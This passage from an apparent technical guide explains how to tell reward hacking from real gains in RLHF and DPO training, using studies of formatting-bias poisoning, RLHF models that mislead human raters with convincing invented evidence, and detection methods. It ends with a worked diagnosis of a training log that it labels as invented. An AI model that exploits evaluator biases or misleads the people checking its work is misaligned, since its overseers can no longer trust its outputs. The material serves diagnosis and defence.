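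Distance from the reference model can't replace a check on fresh samples, because a safe distance differs between models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictable outputs. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at every setting and failed to beat the SFT model, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably at a low learning rate, although they reached similar KL divergence. Each result comes from a single run, so the odd pattern across sizes could be due to chance.

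### Win rates that rise through formatting

Reward hacking can also raise the win rate if the judge has the same weakness as the reward. The two signals then agree, and a developer who looks only for divergence will miss the problem.

*From Lists to Emojis* tests this with formatting. The researchers removed every response containing bold type or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. They measured the resulting bias on 200 pairs with identical content:

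| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the kind tested | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% of the kind tested | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% of the kind tested | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set has 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is only about 500. An unbiased reward model would score near 50% in every cell. The standard error is about 3 points, so the effect is far larger than chance would explain.

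The team then used a reward model trained with both kinds of added pairs, 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists, to tune Llama 3 8B by repeated rounds of DPO:

| | SFT model | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with bold type | 0.4% | 26.9% |
| Responses with lists | 27.0% | 55.6% |
| LC win rate | 10.2% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.0% | 30.7% |
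| HumanEval (programming) | 63.4% | 62.8% |

The LC win rate more than tripled, while the task scores changed by between −0.6 and +3.6 points. Formatting may not explain the whole rise in win rate, because an ordinary run from the same starting model, without the planted pairs, reached an LC win rate of 31.3% and used bold type even more often. The tuning may also have improved the responses in ways that math and programming tests don't measure. The experiment shows that a policy will exploit a formatting bias and that the LC win rate doesn't reveal this, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was false.

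Formatting probably contributed something, because the judge is strongly biased toward it. In pairs that differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with links 87.25%. Judging by the responses that won human votes, people also favor bold type and lists, but less strongly, and they don't favor emojis or links. A human check would therefore catch exploits that use emojis or links, but only partly correct for those that use bold type or lists.

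Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, in 2024 that his team's PPO models scored highly on length-controlled (LC) AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", and he warned against trusting such scores blindly. This is one expert's impression without measurements, but it is notable because length control is meant to remove the advantage of talking too much. Researchers have even reached top LC win rates with a constant response unrelated to the instructions.

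### When people approve of wrong answers

Human approval can also be unreliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models, studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to tune one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after RLHF were correct, without knowing which were which. The researchers could check these judgments because both tasks have reliable answers.

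| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

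The original paper reports that correctness barely increased. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) adapts its results and reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points where approval rose by 9.4. With 250 questions per task, the standard error of such a difference is up to about 4.5 points, so correctness may not have fallen. The 9.4-point rise is only about twice its standard error. The stronger evidence is that approval rose in all three setups and that people accepted many more wrong outputs in each.

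After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often. The flawed reward is therefore a more likely cause than RLHF in general.

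The time limits also helped the models. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read the whole passage. A careful expert review would allow more time, but people who vote on chatbot responses often spend even less. Human checks are most reliable when raters have enough time and a way to verify the answer.

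### Detection methods from 2026

Newer methods are designed to identify the behaviour that earns the reward, instead of only comparing two curves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training, some affecting only the formatting and others damaging the content. If removing bold type lowers a response's score by 0.5, but deleting a necessary step from its argument lowers it by only 0.1, the evaluator is rewarding formatting more than substance, and a rise in score may not reflect better responses. The survey also warns that a policy can adopt a trick such as flattery with little effect on its overall KL divergence.

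Adversarial Reward Auditing works in two stages. First, a "hacker" policy searches for responses that exploit a frozen reward model, while an "auditor" learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. Then, during RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text. In one setting, the proxy reward rose steadily while the score from a more reliable evaluator fell, which the researchers call a scissor curve. Among responses whose proxy reward had improved over the SFT model's, the evaluator rejected a larger share than it did overall. Checking individual responses this way connects the gain in reward to particular bad responses, which comparing two averages can't do. The study concerns reinforcement learning, not DPO, but the same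 check works wherever a proxy can score the policy's outputs.

A detector that works on planted exploits may still miss natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a classifier that uses a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than chance on programs from their own RLHF model. An auditor trained on a hacker policy's exploits could likewise miss an ordinary policy's exploits if they are different.

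### Reading the measurements together

In the table, "proxy" means the proxy reward that a reward model or the labeler assigns to the policy's own responses. "Checks" means human raters or tasks with verifiable answers.

| Held-out accuracy | Proxy | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Checks | Likeliest reading | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Slightly up | Flat, wide error | Flat, wide error | Unclear | A real gain hidden by noise | No gain in a paired test on several thousand prompts |
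| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Poor fit between pairs and outputs | A clear rise in proxy reward on a larger sample |
| Up | Down | Down | Down | Down | Training failure, such as likelihood displacement | A second proxy from the same pairs that rises |
| Up | Up | Up, then down | Up, then down | Up, then down | Overoptimization | No decline when the run is repeated with other seeds |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat or down | Flat | Hacking through length | Raters prefer the new responses at matched length |
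| Up | Up | Up | Up | Flat or down | Hacking that also fools the judge | Careful raters find a gain that the checks missed |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Up | Real improvement that the judge doesn't reward | A second set of raters or tasks shows no gain |

These are only the most likely interpretations. For instance, both win rates would also rise while the checks stayed flat if a model became better at conversation and the only check was a math test. Before concluding that a policy is hacking the reward, the experimenter should name the behaviour responsible and show that removing it lowers the proxy reward without making the responses worse.

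### Diagnosing the invented log

In the invented training log, reward accuracy rose from 63% to 72% and the raw win rate from 20.1% to 20.6%. Suppose the experimenter now makes further measurements, also invented:

| Measurement | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 1,810 characters | 1,840 characters |
| LC win rate | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Mean change in log-probability of preferred responses | −3 | −15 |
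| Implicit reward's accuracy on 1,000 fresh pairs | 61% | 54% |
| Separate reward model's accuracy on the same pairs | 66% | 65% |
| Separate reward model's average score | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Win rate with a second judge | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| Math problems solved | 41% | 41% |

The error bars are the first thing to check because they require no extra work. They rule out chance as an explanation for the gain in accuracy, but they are consistent with either a modest rise or a modest fall in win rate.

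The next check is response length, which is easy to measure because the responses are already saved. They have hardly grown, and the raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates changed by similar amounts, so longer responses don't explain the flat win rate. If the late responses had been 600 characters longer and the LC win rate had dropped by 3 points, quality would probably have fallen despite the flat raw win rate.

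The preferred responses have become less likely. A further drop of 12 in log-probability makes a response about 160,000 times less likely, but over 300 tokens, each token is only about 4% less likely on average. Such a drop is often harmless, so the experimenter should read a sample of the policy's current outputs. Repetition or strange wording would point to a training failure.

The fresh pairs are more informative. For each checkpoint, the experimenter draws two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and asks the original labeler which is better. The implicit reward agrees with the labeler less often at the late checkpoint, by about three standard errors, even though its accuracy on the held-out pairs has risen. The drop is unlikely to come from the late pairs being harder to rank, which could happen if the policy's responses had become more alike. The separate reward model, trained on the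 same preference data, is almost as accurate on the late pairs as on the early ones.

That reward model's average score is also flat, which is the strongest evidence against hacking. The policy has not found a way to earn more reward, either by improving or by exploiting the reward model's errors. Using a second judge, ideally from another model family, makes it less likely that one judge's preferences are hiding an improvement. The second judge's results and the math test scores also show no clear change.

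Finally, human raters compare the two checkpoints on 300 prompts, without knowing which is which, and prefer the late one 51% of the time. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the result rules out a large difference but not a small one. The best explanation is that the pairs poorly match the policy's outputs. The experimenter should collect new pairs from the current policy and has little reason to change the reward.

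The divergence would instead have been evidence of reward hacking if the separate reward model's average score had risen from 0.42 to 0.80 while raters preferred the early checkpoint in 58% of comparisons. The policy would then have been earning more reward for worse responses. The experimenter would next look for what the high-scoring responses have in common, remove it from a sample of them, and score the edited responses.
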